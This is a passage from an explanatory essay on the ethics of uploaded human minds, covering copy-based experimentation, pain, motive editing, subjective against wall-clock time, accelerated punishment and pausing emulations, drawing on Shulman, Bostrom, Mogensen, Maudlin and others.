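Shulman proposes reusing a snapshot of a rested worker, which requires no editing. An operator would save the worker's state regularly to find its most productive moment, then start each new task from that snapshot. Shulman estimates that this could multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

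Longer tasks are harder, because a worker restarted from the same snapshot forgets everything learned since it was taken. Suppose a worker stays at peak for an hour and needs 20 minutes to read the background to a job, which leaves each copy 40 useful minutes. Shulman's solution is to take a new snapshot after the reading, so that later copies can start work at once. But those copies start 20 minutes more tired. After six hours of reading, the operator would have an informed worker who needed a break, while a worker restored from the old snapshot would be rested but know nothing about the job.

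The worker could sleep, which would use computing time, or the operator could try to remove the tiredness. Sotala mentions the second option, editing the brain state to eliminate the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. Part of this edit could work like caffeine, which blocks the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain during waking hours and makes people sleepy. But sleep also helps the brain store memories, so an upload kept awake this way would lose that benefit, and replacing sleep completely would require knowing everything it does.

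### Testing edits on copies

Sotala describes how an upload could look for useful edits by copying itself thousands or even millions of times, giving the copies different modifications and deleting the ones that turned out harmful or useless. In Shulman's version, the most successful copies become the template for the next round. The blogger jefftk (2013) adds in *The Impact of Running People on Computers* that copying would allow randomised trials in which the treatment and control groups are the same person.

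Such trials could be far smaller than ordinary ones. A common rule of thumb for the number of subjects needed in each group is

n = 16 × (s / d)²

where s is the typical spread in the subjects' scores and d is the difference the researchers hope to detect. If people's scores on a memory test have a spread of 15 points, detecting a 3-point improvement takes 400 people per group. Copies of one person would still vary, because small differences grow in a chaotic system, but they would vary less. With a spread of 5 points, 45 copies per group would be enough. The result would apply only to that person, though, and an edit that helped one upload might harm another.

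Side effects that take years to appear are a bigger problem. Sotala acknowledges that some modifications could cause unseen long-term harm and suggests testing the copies over an extended period. Testing an edit for ten years in 1,000 copies would mean running 10,000 subjective years of life. At a hundred times human speed, the trial would take only 37 days, but every copy would still experience ten years. If the edit caused a serious mental illness in 5% of them, 50 people would become ill in a test meant to protect the original. The other 950 would each have ten years of their own memories and would probably have strong views about whether they should be deleted.

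Shulman expects most experimental alterations to leave emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and says the method is feasible only if experimenters can delete the failures. According to the paper, some people might accept this. Those who care about their projects, or about whether any copy of them survives, might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. That view may hold for a short, painless test, but it is much less convincing for a copy that spends months in terror, because the suffering has happened whatever anyone believes about identity.

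Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine what an emulation might experience while being developed by trial and error. In their story, a company averages brain scans from thousands of volunteers to make an emulation called Emma, then adjusts her connections and settings until she works. Her thinking comes to resemble a dream or psychosis after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, and becomes coherent after about a million more. Bradley and Saad don't predict that a typical emulation would go through this, but they argue that such wrongs would be easy to commit and that developers should wait until they know how to avoid them.

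An upload of one person would start in a better position than Emma, because its settings would come from a brain that already worked. But filling in the values that a scan can't measure would probably take similar trial and error, and early attempts might be conscious during some of it.

Consent doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose Ada, the upload from the earlier example, agrees to a painful test on a copy of herself. The copy remembers agreeing, but it is the one in pain, and it may change its mind. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg leaves open whether such experiments could be moral, and notes that current rules on self-experimentation would forbid them even for volunteers.

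### Pain, animals and damaged minds

Researchers would probably emulate animals before people, so the first minds edited this way could be virtual mice. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. According to BioEdge, the rule is that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail is cruel if pinching a real mouse's tail is.

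Nobody can prove whether software suffers, so the argument compares how bad each possible mistake would be. Giving a virtual painkiller to an emulated mouse that feels nothing wastes a little effort, but withholding it from one that feels pain is cruel. Someone who agrees with Searle that programs have no minds could still accept the rule, as long as they weren't completely certain.

Sandberg's suggestions include virtual painkillers and leaving the pain systems out of the model. According to an article carried by MacSurfer, anyone who knew enough to build a digital brain capable of suffering should also know enough to bypass its pain centres. That doesn't follow if engineers can build the brain without knowing how it works.

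Some pain would be easy to prevent without any such understanding. Pain from an injury reaches the brain as signals from the body, and a virtual body needn't send them. Other pain starts or persists inside the nervous system. Many people who lose a limb still feel pain where it used to be, and an upload that had lost its whole body might have the same trouble. Stopping such pain would require changing the brain model itself. Leaving out pain systems also limits what an emulated animal can be used for, since a mouse that can't feel pain will behave differently from one that can.

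Comparing emulations to animals and patients raises problems when an edit or a scan goes wrong. Sandberg points out that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which people would have a duty to care for. According to MercatorNet, Sandberg argues that if it is wrong to let a human patient die, it is wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition, and that this could leave society with many emulation "patients". Sandberg isn't sure whether it would be acceptable to store them until someone can make a better version. This is a serious problem for Shulman's method, which depends on deleting these minds.

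### Shaping what an upload wants

Some proposals go beyond comfort and productivity and would change what an upload cares about. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considered influencing an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a summary of the book, suggests this could work because drugs can already affect people's values and motivations to a limited extent. Bostrom left open whether the method would be precise enough to keep an emulation safe as it became more capable.

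*Superintelligence 22*, a reading-group guide to the book *Superintelligence*, doubts that drugs could correct an upload's values in detail. A drug might make someone more trusting or less aggressive, but it's hard to imagine one that corrects a slightly mistaken idea of human happiness. If scientists could design such a drug, the guide argues, they would already understand values so well that they would hardly need it. This objection seems right about detailed values, but it is weaker against a modest aim, such as making an upload calmer under pressure.

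A commenter on the guide worries that brains are robust only against problems animals face, such as ageing or injury, and that digital edits could affect parts of the mind that have no such robustness. Ordinary drugs already change every accessible receptor of a given type, and most people recover from them, so edits that imitate familiar drugs may be relatively safe. The worry applies more to edits that no chemical could produce.

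Shulman suggests selecting for trustworthy motives instead of creating them by editing. An operator could put copies of a promising upload through psychological tests and staged situations, examine their software for signs of disloyalty, and then keep using the snapshot that passed. Each copy would work for a limited time before being deleted, so it would have little chance to develop different values. This method can only find motives that some person already has.

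Uploads might also want to edit themselves, and Sotala gives an example of how this could go wrong. An upload distressed by the deaths of its friends could give itself the delusion that they were still alive. It would then no longer be distressed or see any reason to undo the edit. An edit that dulled grief without changing beliefs would be less dangerous, because the upload would still know that its friends had died and could decide to reverse the edit.

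Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, see the same problem with changes to motives. A person might choose an edit without foreseeing its drawbacks, and the new motives might then make them unwilling to go back. Employers, governments or religious groups could also press people to accept edits that made them more loyal. An edited mind might say it was happy with the result because of the edit itself, so its answer would prove little. Bostrom and Shulman therefore say that informed consent is not always enough to protect digital minds, and that people should avoid creating a miserable mind even if it would approve of its own creation.

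One safeguard they propose is to let an earlier saved state judge the edit. Ada would make a snapshot on Monday and then accept an edit that made her more ambitious. A month later, an operator would start the Monday snapshot and show it how the edited Ada had been living. If the earlier Ada disliked what she saw, she could veto the change.

This check would catch many mistakes, because the edit could not have influenced the earlier Ada who judges it. It works less well when the original state is the problem. An earlier Ada who was addicted to something might veto the cure, and a severely depressed one might see no point in recovery. A long series of small edits could also pass if each judge came from just before the latest change, so the operator would need to consult a much older snapshot as well. By the time of a veto, the edited Ada would have lived for a month and might want to stay as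 she was. Enforcing the veto would mean changing or ending a mind that had not agreed to it.

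## Does a mind that runs faster experience more?

Suppose an edit being tested on a copy of an uploaded mind leaves the copy in mild pain for ten subjective years, which pass in 37 days of real time. The copy may not suffer as much as a person who is in pain for ten years. Some philosophers think it would, while others doubt that running a mind faster can multiply its suffering.

### Processing, judgement and feeling

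How much processing a mind does, how much time it judges has passed, and how long that time felt can all differ. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), gives the example of someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes before, during and ever after that it lasts five. The mistake doesn't make the pain any less bad, so how bad it is can't depend on how long the person judges it to last.

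Felt duration is the experience of time passing slowly or quickly. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. There is some evidence that this feeling is separate from a person's judgement of how long something lasts. In tests with sounds lasting up to half a minute, people's sense that time was dragging or flying had no relation to their estimates of the sounds' length. But there is little research on felt duration, and some reports of it may be misleading. People who say that an evening flew by may just have looked at a clock and been surprised.

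A fast upload might not feel anything odd about time. If its virtual world ran at the same speed as its mind, an hour there would seem like an ordinary hour. Mogensen accepts that time probably feels normal to any mind that perceives the world in its usual way, whether a person's, a hummingbird's or a fast emulation's. To compare such minds, he suggests finding out what changes in a person's mind when time seems to slow down, and then asking whether another mind normally has more or less of whatever changed.

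### The case for counting subjective time

In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* (2006), Bostrom asks whether a desire should count for more if someone has held it for longer. In his main example, Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and after they die someone has to paint a wall. Alice wanted it yellow all her life, while Bob wanted it blue for his first hour and green for his second. Bostrom divides their lives into one-minute slices, which he calls point-individuals, and gives each slice one vote. Yellow gets 120 votes, and blue and green get 60 each, so the painter should choose yellow. In general, other things being equal, a desire's weight is proportional to how long someone holds it.

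Bostrom makes an upload's number of slices per hour proportional to the speed of its computer, so an upload at k = 1,000 has a thousand times as many as a person. His main reason is that an operator can pause an upload. If wall-clock time counted instead, an upload could give any wish enormous weight by having itself suspended for long enough. A slow upload is equivalent to a fast one that pauses after every tick of the computer's clock, so its wishes shouldn't gain weight from the waiting either. Likewise, a person who wants to be king doesn't gain a better claim to the throne by spending several thousand years in a dreamless sleep.

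Bostrom's subjective time is an amount of processing, not a count of thoughts or a measure of how long an interval feels. A meditator who holds one unchanging idea in mind for an hour still lives through an hour of subjective time, because the neurons stay active throughout. Someone on amphetamines may have more thoughts per hour but spend less subjective time on each. Bostrom sets aside felt duration because a wish shouldn't count for less just because the person was happy and time seemed to pass quickly. Mogensen's arguments about felt duration therefore don't automatically apply to Bostrom's measure.

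The 2006 argument is about desires, and pain could work differently. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky extend the idea to experiences with their Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. They propose that if the length of an experience matters morally in its own right, its subjective length is what counts. They acknowledge that they don't argue for this principle.

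Their examples show why it matters whether time is measured subjectively or by the wall clock. If someone drops a coffee mug in front of an upload running at 1,000 times normal speed (k = 1,000), the upload can finish the morning paper and send a few emails while the mug falls, because one wall-clock second gives it about 17 subjective minutes. A four-year prison sentence for the same upload could mean four wall-clock years, which it would experience as 4,000 years, or four subjective years, which would pass in about 35 hours.

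Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask whom to help first if a fast AI and a human are both in pain. If a technician needs ten minutes to treat either one, an upload at k = 1,000 that is treated second spends almost seven subjective days in pain waiting, compared with ten minutes for a human. On their principle, the upload should go first, unless the human's pain is about a thousand times worse.

Bostrom and Shulman put the idea into a formula:

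duration of experience = wall-clock time × speed of computation

If speed is measured relative to a human brain, this is the same as multiplying wall-clock time by k. They add that a computer that runs the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience, while running the program twice produces twice as much. They offer these claims very tentatively, as proposals for discussion.

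### The clock-speed argument

Many people find one argument for this view especially persuasive. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A program that receives the same inputs goes through the same states in the same order at any speed.
2. What an upload experiences depends only on which states occur and in what order.
3. The upload therefore has the same experience at any speed.
4. How bad a pain feels to someone depends only on their experience.
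5. An hour of pain that a computer runs in one second is therefore as bad as an ordinary hour of pain.

Step 1 is true of any program that gives repeatable results, as the toy network of three neurons does. Step 2 is a claim about consciousness, and anyone who thinks experience depends on the physical workings of the hardware can reject it.

In *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, Kalish defends part of step 2 by imagining a conversation with someone whose mind is running slowly. If their experience didn't slow down with their mental processes, they could experience the end of the conversation before it happened. That would be absurd, so experience must keep pace with processing.

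This is a good reason to think that a slow upload has the same experiences in the same order, but it doesn't show whether the slow run contains the same amount of experience. A film shown at half speed has the same frames in the same order but takes twice as long to watch. "The same experience" in step 3 could mean the same sequence or the same quantity, and the conclusion in step 5 follows only if it means the same quantity.

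### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen examines what felt duration might consist of and argues that it has no importance in itself. On this view, if two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock, one isn't worse just because it feels longer.

The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain why time seems to slow down in accidents like the student's with the theory that this happens when thoughts speed up relative to outside events. Mogensen finds this plausible but sees no reason why racing thoughts should make a pain worse by themselves. They could make it worse indirectly, for instance if the person panicked and the pain became more intense, but Mogensen is asking only about duration.

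The theory also implies that an upload at k = 1,000 watching the physical world would see everything slow down, while an identical upload in an equally fast virtual world would not. If felt duration set the badness of pain, the first upload's headache could be far worse than the second's merely because of what it was watching. This strange result supports Mogensen's view that felt duration is the wrong measure, although Bostrom's version of subjective time avoids the problem because both uploads do the same amount of processing.

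Another theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. There is some evidence for frames. People looking at a spinning disc under steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. Flicker tests suggest that some animals may have faster frames than humans. People see a flashing light as continuous once it reaches about 60 flashes a second, but for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, it has to reach 146.

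Mogensen considers two reasons why more frames might make a pain worse. The first is that a mind with faster frames would notice brief peaks that a slower mind averages out. Suppose the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity, so that strong pains are disproportionately bad. If a pain alternates rapidly between intensities of 2 and 8, a slow mind feels a steady 5, with a badness of 25. A fast mind feels both levels, with an average badness of 34. This reason doesn't apply to a steady pain, which has no peaks.

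The other reason depends on there being unnoticed gaps between frames. If each frame of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, then packing the frames closer together can fill the gaps with pain. Once the gaps have gone, the pain is worse by a factor of

1 + y/x

If conscious frames last 40 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 60, filling the gaps could make a pain at most 2.5 times worse. For it to become a thousand times worse this way, people would have to be conscious for only a thousandth of their waking lives. The pain would be worse because more wall-clock time was spent in it, so this explanation doesn't support the idea that subjective time matters.

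Running an emulation faster would shorten the frames and the gaps by the same factor, so it wouldn't produce even this limited increase. At k = 1,000, the frames in the example would last 0.04 milliseconds and the gaps 0.06, and pain would still fill 40% of each wall-clock second.

### His answer to the clock-speed argument

Mogensen presents the clock-speed argument through an imaginary woman called Simone. Tiny probes record everything that happens in her nervous system throughout her life. After her death, people use the recordings to run simulations of her life. Some finish in under an hour, while others take decades. Each simulated Simone has the same experiences in the same order, and none can tell how fast she is running. Many people conclude that all these lives contain the same amount of pleasure and pain.

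He replies that experiences can be impossible to tell apart without being equally bad. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels an unchanging pain for one second, or for two seconds, and then ceases to exist. Every moment t of the shorter pain can be matched with the moment 2t of the longer one. The two-second pain is surely worse, even though the mind could never tell which of the two it was in.

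Matching moments in the Simones' lives by either wall-clock time or subjective time assumes that the chosen clock is the one that counts. So neither side can argue from the fact that the Simones can't tell their lives apart without first deciding which clock to use.

This example refutes the claim that indistinguishable pains must be equally bad, but it doesn't support measuring pain by wall-clock time rather than by the amount of processing. If the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, the two-second pain involves twice as much processing, so Bostrom would also call it worse.

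Mogensen also considers the argument that speed can't matter because a mind is a computation. The mathematical description of a computation lists the states and their order but doesn't specify how long each one takes. Mogensen answers that this is a well-known limitation of the description, since real thinking takes time and a complete account of it would have to include how much. The reply seems right, but it shows only that leaving out duration doesn't make duration irrelevant. Mogensen still needs a positive reason to think that a slower run contains more pain.

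### Replies to Mogensen

Kalish agrees that felt duration comes from the speed of thought but argues that it matters anyway. Kalish borrows a game from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a player lives an entire simulated life in a few minutes. If you discovered that your life so far had been such a game, measuring experience by wall-clock time would imply that all your friendships and griefs amounted to a few minutes of it, which Kalish finds impossible to accept. The intuition is even stronger for pain, since few people would choose half a second of agony that felt like a million years over one ordinary second of it.

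False memories could produce some of the same reaction, since a player who spent only a few minutes in the game but woke with implanted memories of decades would be just as shocked. Kalish acknowledges this and still thinks that the life really lived matters more than the one falsely remembered. It is hard to explain why, because the two sides agree about what the fast player feels at each moment and disagree only about how to add the moments up.

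The thesis offers a way of adding them. Let E(t) be how good or bad an experience is at wall-clock time t, and let T(t) be how much subjective time the mind has gone through by then. Someone who cares about the total amount of pleasure or pain in the world might calculate

total = ∫ E(t) dt

Someone who starts from the person and asks how much has happened to them might calculate

total = ∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

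where T′(t) is the rate at which the mind is running. For an upload at constant speed, T′(t) equals k, and the second total is k times the first. A pain of intensity 2 that lasts ten wall-clock seconds comes to 20 on the first calculation. On the second, it comes to 20,000 at k = 1,000, in agreement with Bostrom and Shulman's formula.

The second calculation assumes that the person in pain is the stream of thought. According to Kalish, Mogensen replied in discussion that people might just as well identify with their feelings as with their thoughts, in which case the speed of thought has no special role.

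Kalish also compares experience with other things that happen in a brain. If a brain runs at half speed, the same number of neurons fire, and the brain uses the same amount of hormone even though each molecule takes twice as long to process. It would be odd for experience to be the one thing that increased. Kalish concedes that consciousness might be an exception, and that an unchanging mental state is a hard case for the comparison.

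Digital hardware makes the comparison stronger. Suppose an upload runs at k = 0.001 with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, so the computer completes one step every 100 milliseconds. A slow processor might need all 100 milliseconds to calculate the step, while a fast one might finish in 0.1 milliseconds and sit idle for the other 99.9. Uploads on the two processors would go through the same states on the same schedule, and nobody talking to them could tell which was which.

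Anyone who measures pain by wall-clock time has to decide whether to count the time when the computer is idle between updates. If that time counts, a computer can add to an upload's suffering while it computes nothing. If it doesn't, the upload on the slow processor suffers a thousand times as much as its twin, even though both have the same thoughts and make the same complaints. Mogensen mentions that consciousness could hold an experience in place until the next update, as a screen holds an image, which would be a reason to count the idle time. But then an upload paused in the middle of a pain might go on hurting until someone restarted it.

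Subjective time also has a weakness, because its unit comes from biology. We can't measure it by counting the computer's updates, since halving the time step doubles the updates without giving the upload a longer life. A mind that wasn't copied from a brain would have no original to supply the unit. Mogensen raises a similar worry about comparing the amount of thinking in very different minds, which he likens to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

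For uploads of human brains, the case for measuring experience by subjective time looks stronger than the case for clock time. Mogensen shows that several popular arguments for subjective time fail, but using clock time makes the amount of suffering depend on hardware details that make no difference to the mind.

### One year of mild pain at three speeds

Suppose three uploads of the same person each experience one subjective year of mild pain. One unit in the table is how bad a year of that pain is for an ordinary human.

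| Speed factor (k) | Wall-clock time | Badness by subjective time | Badness by wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 1 | 1,000 |

Measured by wall-clock time, the slowest upload's subjective year of pain is a million times as bad as the fastest one's, although all three would describe it in the same words. If each upload instead spends one wall-clock year in pain, each counts as one unit on the wall-clock view, but on the subjective view the fastest counts as 1,000 units, the middle one as 1 and the slowest as 0.001.

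The choice of clock would affect how a society divided its resources. Running an upload at twice the speed takes roughly twice the computing power. If subjective time counts, a given amount of computing produces about the same happiness at any speed. If wall-clock time counts, it produces the most happiness when used to run contented minds extremely slowly. At Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest uploads, one pleasant subjective second would count as 317 years of pleasure. For an upload running at k = 1,000, 80 happy subjective years would count as 29 days.

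Whether faster minds experience more would also affect how much digital minds matter compared with people. Mogensen notes that Shulman and Bostrom cite high speeds as one reason digital minds could account for most of the well-being in the future. If speed doesn't add experience, digital minds might still account for most well-being because there could be so many of them, but each fast mind would count for no more per day than a person.

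Someone unsure whether subjective time or wall-clock time counts would still have a reason to run an upload faster during unavoidable pain. If subjective time counts, speed makes the pain no worse, and if wall-clock time counts, it makes the pain less bad. But other people would have less time to step in. If an overseer took an hour to notice the pain, an upload at k = 1,000 would already have been in pain for six subjective weeks.

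### Prison sentences at high speed

In *Enhanced punishment* (2013), the philosopher Roache discussed how technology might make punishment more severe without making it inhumane. She was writing on the day a British court sentenced the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old they had starved, tortured and killed, to at least thirty years in prison, which she called almost laughably inadequate. One possibility was to upload a criminal's mind and run it a million times faster than a brain. The upload could then serve a thousand-year sentence in eight and a half hours, and a few more hours would allow several hundred subjective years of rehabilitation.

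Roache doubted that this could ever be a practical punishment, because nobody may ever be sure that the upload is the person who committed the crime. Newspapers still reported that she favoured it. In *The future of punishment* (2014), she replied that she endorsed none of the methods she had described and was using them to examine what punishment is for. She accepted that the first post was unusually emotional and should have distinguished more clearly between raising an idea and supporting it.

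Roache's puzzle is about retributive punishment, which is meant to be in proportion to the crime. She points out that rules against inhumane treatment make this hard to achieve when the crime was extremely cruel. Lengthening the sentence may not solve the problem, even if conditions are decent. The philosopher Luke Davies argues in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* (2014) that a thousand years of simulated hard labour would do such severe psychological damage that it would amount to torture, even if nobody touched the prisoner's body. A commenter on Roache's first post adds that states wanting crueller punishments could already use whips and starvation, without new technology.

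Davies's objection assumes that the thousand years count. By wall-clock time, the prisoner has had one bad working day, which is hard to see as torture. Someone who measures pain by the wall clock could still object to the sentence's lasting effects, since the prisoner would come out with a thousand years of memories and probably a ruined mind. But suppose the operator then deleted the upload and restored a snapshot from that morning. There would be no lasting effects, only the suffering itself to object to. If that suffering still seems monstrous, wall-clock time can't be the right measure of it.

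Prison also serves purposes that depend on wall-clock time, such as keeping dangerous people away from everyone else. A prisoner who serves a subjective thousand years in one day is back among possible victims that evening. Slow sentences have the opposite problem. An upload that spent four wall-clock years in prison at k = 0.001 would experience only a day and a half, but would miss four years of its children's lives. A court that sentenced uploads would have to set both a subjective term and a wall-clock one.

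## What happens to a mind when it is paused?

Slowing an upload far enough brings it to a stop. Wall-clock time then passes while subjective time does not.

### Why a pause is undetectable from within

An emulation computes each new state from the previous state and any new input, so the length of a pause between steps is not part of the calculation. If an operator stopped the toy network of three neurons after step 5, kept its full state for a century and then resumed it, neuron A's charge at step 6 would still be 0.55.

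An upload can notice something only if its brain activity changes, and a perfect pause changes none of it. If an operator paused Ada halfway through a word, she would finish the word after resuming and remember saying it without a break. *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) makes the same point about closed simulations, which contain both a mind and its surroundings. Nobody inside one can detect how slowly the computer is running it.

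The pause has to cover the virtual surroundings as well as the brain, though. If the operator stopped Ada's brain but left her virtual room running, she would see the clock on the wall jump when her brain restarted. Analogue hardware such as BrainScaleS would be harder to pause, because its neurons hold real electrical charge, which would leak away during the pause.

Ada would normally find out that she had been paused as soon as she received anything from outside. An internet clock would show a later time than she expected, or the person on a video call would be gone. An operator could hide a short pause by delaying what she saw. After an hour's pause, the operator could show her the street outside on an hour's delay and play the recording 5% too fast, which would bring her up to date in 20 hours. This wouldn't work in a conversation, because the other person would have lived through the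 missing hour and might ask where she had been.

### Is anything experienced during a pause?

A brain takes a few tenths of a second to notice a green light. An emulation that advances 0.1 milliseconds per step needs 3,000 steps to cover 0.3 seconds of brain activity. A snapshot taken partway through contains everything the emulation needs to finish noticing the light, but not the finished perception. The emulation makes no further progress toward that perception until it resumes.

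Most theories connect experience with activity. In *Computation and Consciousness*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989) argued that what someone feels at a given time depends on the physical activity at that time. If so, a paused upload feels nothing. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) reach a similar conclusion from functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. They accept that a simulated brain could be conscious, but say that a static file containing a connectome could not, because nothing happens in it.

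Mogensen suggests that an experience might persist unchanged between updates, in which case a pain could last through a pause. No experiment could rule this out, because the upload would remember nothing from the pause. But without some independent reason, it is hard to believe in an experience that has no effects.

A paused mind could remain conscious according to integrated information theory, because under the theory even silent neurons contribute to consciousness if they are ready to fire. Its supporters accept that a brain with almost no activity might be conscious. A conventional computer would score very low on the theory's measure of consciousness, whether running or paused. But if an upload were built from artificial neurons with the right physical connections, its experience might continue through a pause that left them powered and able to respond, though cutting the power would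 end it.

On Searle's biological view, a conventional upload has no experience to interrupt, so pausing it is no different from pausing a film.

Another worry is that the experience after a pause might belong to someone else. *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) argues that a brain that stopped completely and then restarted would host a new consciousness. It reasons that an exact replica of the brain would have a separate consciousness, so a brain's structure can't determine whose consciousness it produces, and there is no reason to expect the same one after a restart. The argument is awkward for uploads because a digital computer always leaves gaps between updates. If each gap ends one consciousness and begins another, an upload with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds might go through 10,000 consciousnesses every subjective second. Anyone who claims that only long gaps matter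 has to explain what happens in a long gap that doesn't happen in a short one.

### One step a year

If an operator ran Ada at one step a year, noticing the green light would take 3,000 years and one subjective second would take 10,000. Maudlin imagined a still slower machine that completes one cycle every thousand years and spends the other 999 with its parts scattered. He found it very odd that such a machine might be conscious, but could not turn that oddness into an objection to the idea that running the right program is enough for consciousness.

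*The hard problem and the measurement problem* gives the example of a wooden device that slowly works through a row of X and O symbols drawn in the sand, following the same program as a supercomputer that simulates a conscious android. The paper argues that anyone who thinks the supercomputer produces experience must accept that the sand does too.

Functionalists can resist this if they think timing is part of what makes a brain conscious. Kanai and Ma allow for that view, saying that if consciousness depends on continuity in time or a steady flow of energy, a simulation must reproduce those features too. But they don't say how much continuity would be enough. Without a threshold, it is hard to object to a simulation that runs one step a year without also objecting to ordinary digital emulation, which has the same gaps between steps, only shorter.

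### Steps out of order

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a man called Paul Durham experiments on an uploaded copy of himself. Durham's computer jumps ten seconds ahead in the copy's mental life and then works out the states in between in reverse order, but the copy notices nothing unusual.

*Dust*, a reader's essay, objects that no computer could produce the final state, with its memories of the ten seconds, without first calculating the states that led to it. In *The Dust Theory*, his answers to readers' questions, Egan agrees this is almost certainly right. He included the jump because it was the simplest way to dramatise the idea. A possible version would calculate the ten seconds in normal order using an obscure code, then write the states out again in their usual form in any order.

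That version makes the experiment much less informative. The obscure calculation has already gone through every step of the copy's thinking, so it may already have produced the experience, in which case the reversed states would only be a record of it. Egan also concedes that the copy's report proves nothing, because its final state is the same however the computer reached it.

The novel then suggests that a mind's states could be scattered through space and time like dust, with no computer connecting them, and still form a conscious life. Egan does not take this very seriously, although he has not heard a purely logical refutation. His main objection is that if every such arrangement produced a mind, far more minds would find themselves in chaos than in a world as orderly as ours. A comment on the forum discussion *getting over dust theory* points out that nobody could interact with a scattered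 mind.

Someone can believe that Ada survives a pause without believing any of this. When an operator resumes her, each of her states still comes from the one before it, and she can still respond to whatever happens next.

### Replaying a recording

A computer could also store every state Ada passes through in an hour and later load those states in order without calculating anything. Recovering lost time by feeding a backup its old inputs is different, because the emulation then calculates each state again. In a replay of stored states, Ada's neurons no longer affect one another, so if someone changed one state, the next would still be the same as before.

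Maudlin used a machine of this kind to argue that consciousness can't consist in running a program. He started with Klara, a clockwork computer whose memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Suppose Klara runs a program that is said to produce a toothache. Maudlin rearranged the troughs in the order Klara visits them and replaced Klara with a simple arm, which moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs just as Klara did. The arm would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't computing anything interesting, and someone who believes that running the program produces the toothache would say that the arm has none.

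Maudlin then attached a float to each trough and connected it by a chain to a spare copy of Klara, frozen at the matching point in the program. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would move and release that copy, which would take over. He called the whole machine Olympia. It would respond correctly whatever the troughs held, so it counts as running the program. But when the troughs hold their original amounts, no float moves, every spare Klara stays frozen, and Olympia does almost exactly what the arm did alone. If running the program produces a toothache, then Olympia has a toothache and the arm alone does not, even though they differ only in machinery that stays still throughout the run.

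*Conscious Computations* replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the computation a machine carries out. Kanai and Ma argue more specifically that the parts that would respond to different circumstances must also help produce what is happening now. Klara's working parts do both, but Olympia's spare copies do nothing, so adding them to the arm does not create a mind.

This reply fits pausing well, because a resumed upload uses the same working parts as before. Its implications for neurons that happen to be silent are less clear. An event-driven program skips these neurons, while other programs keep updating them. It would be strange if the choice of program changed how much of Ada's brain contributed to her experience.

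*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) applies the same problem to living brains. In its thought experiment, experimenters record every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button. Electrodes then force each neuron to repeat its recorded activity, overriding the signals from other neurons, and she presses the button again. Next, the experimenters block all her synapses, which doesn't change the firing. Finally, they cut out her visual cortex and replay its part separately. If firing alone produces experience, she still sees green, and would even if her neurons were scattered across the world.

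According to Gidon and colleagues, two leading functionalist theories do not clearly rule this out. One links consciousness to information the brain broadcasts widely, and the other to the brain's monitoring of its own states. A replay could reproduce both patterns. Integrated information theory implies that she loses consciousness as soon as the replay begins, because her neurons no longer influence one another. Searle's view might allow her to stay conscious, since the tissue is alive and spikes still travel along its fibres. A later paper, *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulates the experiment with a simple artificial brain. The simulation makes the steps concrete, but it can't show whether anything is felt.

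### Stopping and restarting a human brain

Surgeons come closest to pausing a person when they repair the aorta, the body's main artery. Some repairs require them to stop the blood flow. A warm brain can survive this for only about five minutes, so they cool the patient first. In a 2001 study of 109 patients at the University of Pennsylvania, electrodes on the scalp stopped detecting brain activity at about 18°C on average, though the temperature varied widely between patients.

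Cooling slows the brain's chemistry, so the brain can go longer without blood. A New York team estimated in 1999 that the brain's oxygen use falls to 24% of normal at 20°C and 16% at 15°C. This would extend the safe period without blood from five minutes to about 21 minutes at 20°C and 31 minutes at 15°C. In 2014, Yale surgeons reported on 490 patients whose deeply cooled brains had gone without blood for about half an hour on average. Around 2% of the patients died, and a similar share had strokes.

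GOT ICE, an American trial published in 2024, randomly assigned about 300 surgical patients to be cooled to one of three temperature ranges, from below 20°C up to 28°C. Four weeks after surgery, the groups scored about the same on overall tests of thinking, although the coldest group kept more of one type of verbal memory. The surgeons kept some blood flowing to the brain, so the trial is better evidence about cooling the brain than about stopping it.

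These patients wake with their memories and personalities, which is good evidence that a person's long-term memories don't depend on continuous electrical activity. In a more extreme example, Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported in 2015 that *C. elegans* worms trained to respond to a smell still did so after being frozen in liquid nitrogen and revived.

Cooling a patient's brain for surgery is very different from pausing an upload. The patient is already under anaesthetic, activity fades over many minutes, and some neurons may keep firing too weakly for scalp electrodes to detect. Chemical damage also keeps building up in the cooled brain, whereas a well-kept file stays the same. The patient doesn't wake in the middle of an interrupted thought. These operations support the idea that a person can survive a long break in brain activity, but they don't test whether a single experience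 can continue across one.

### When pausing does harm

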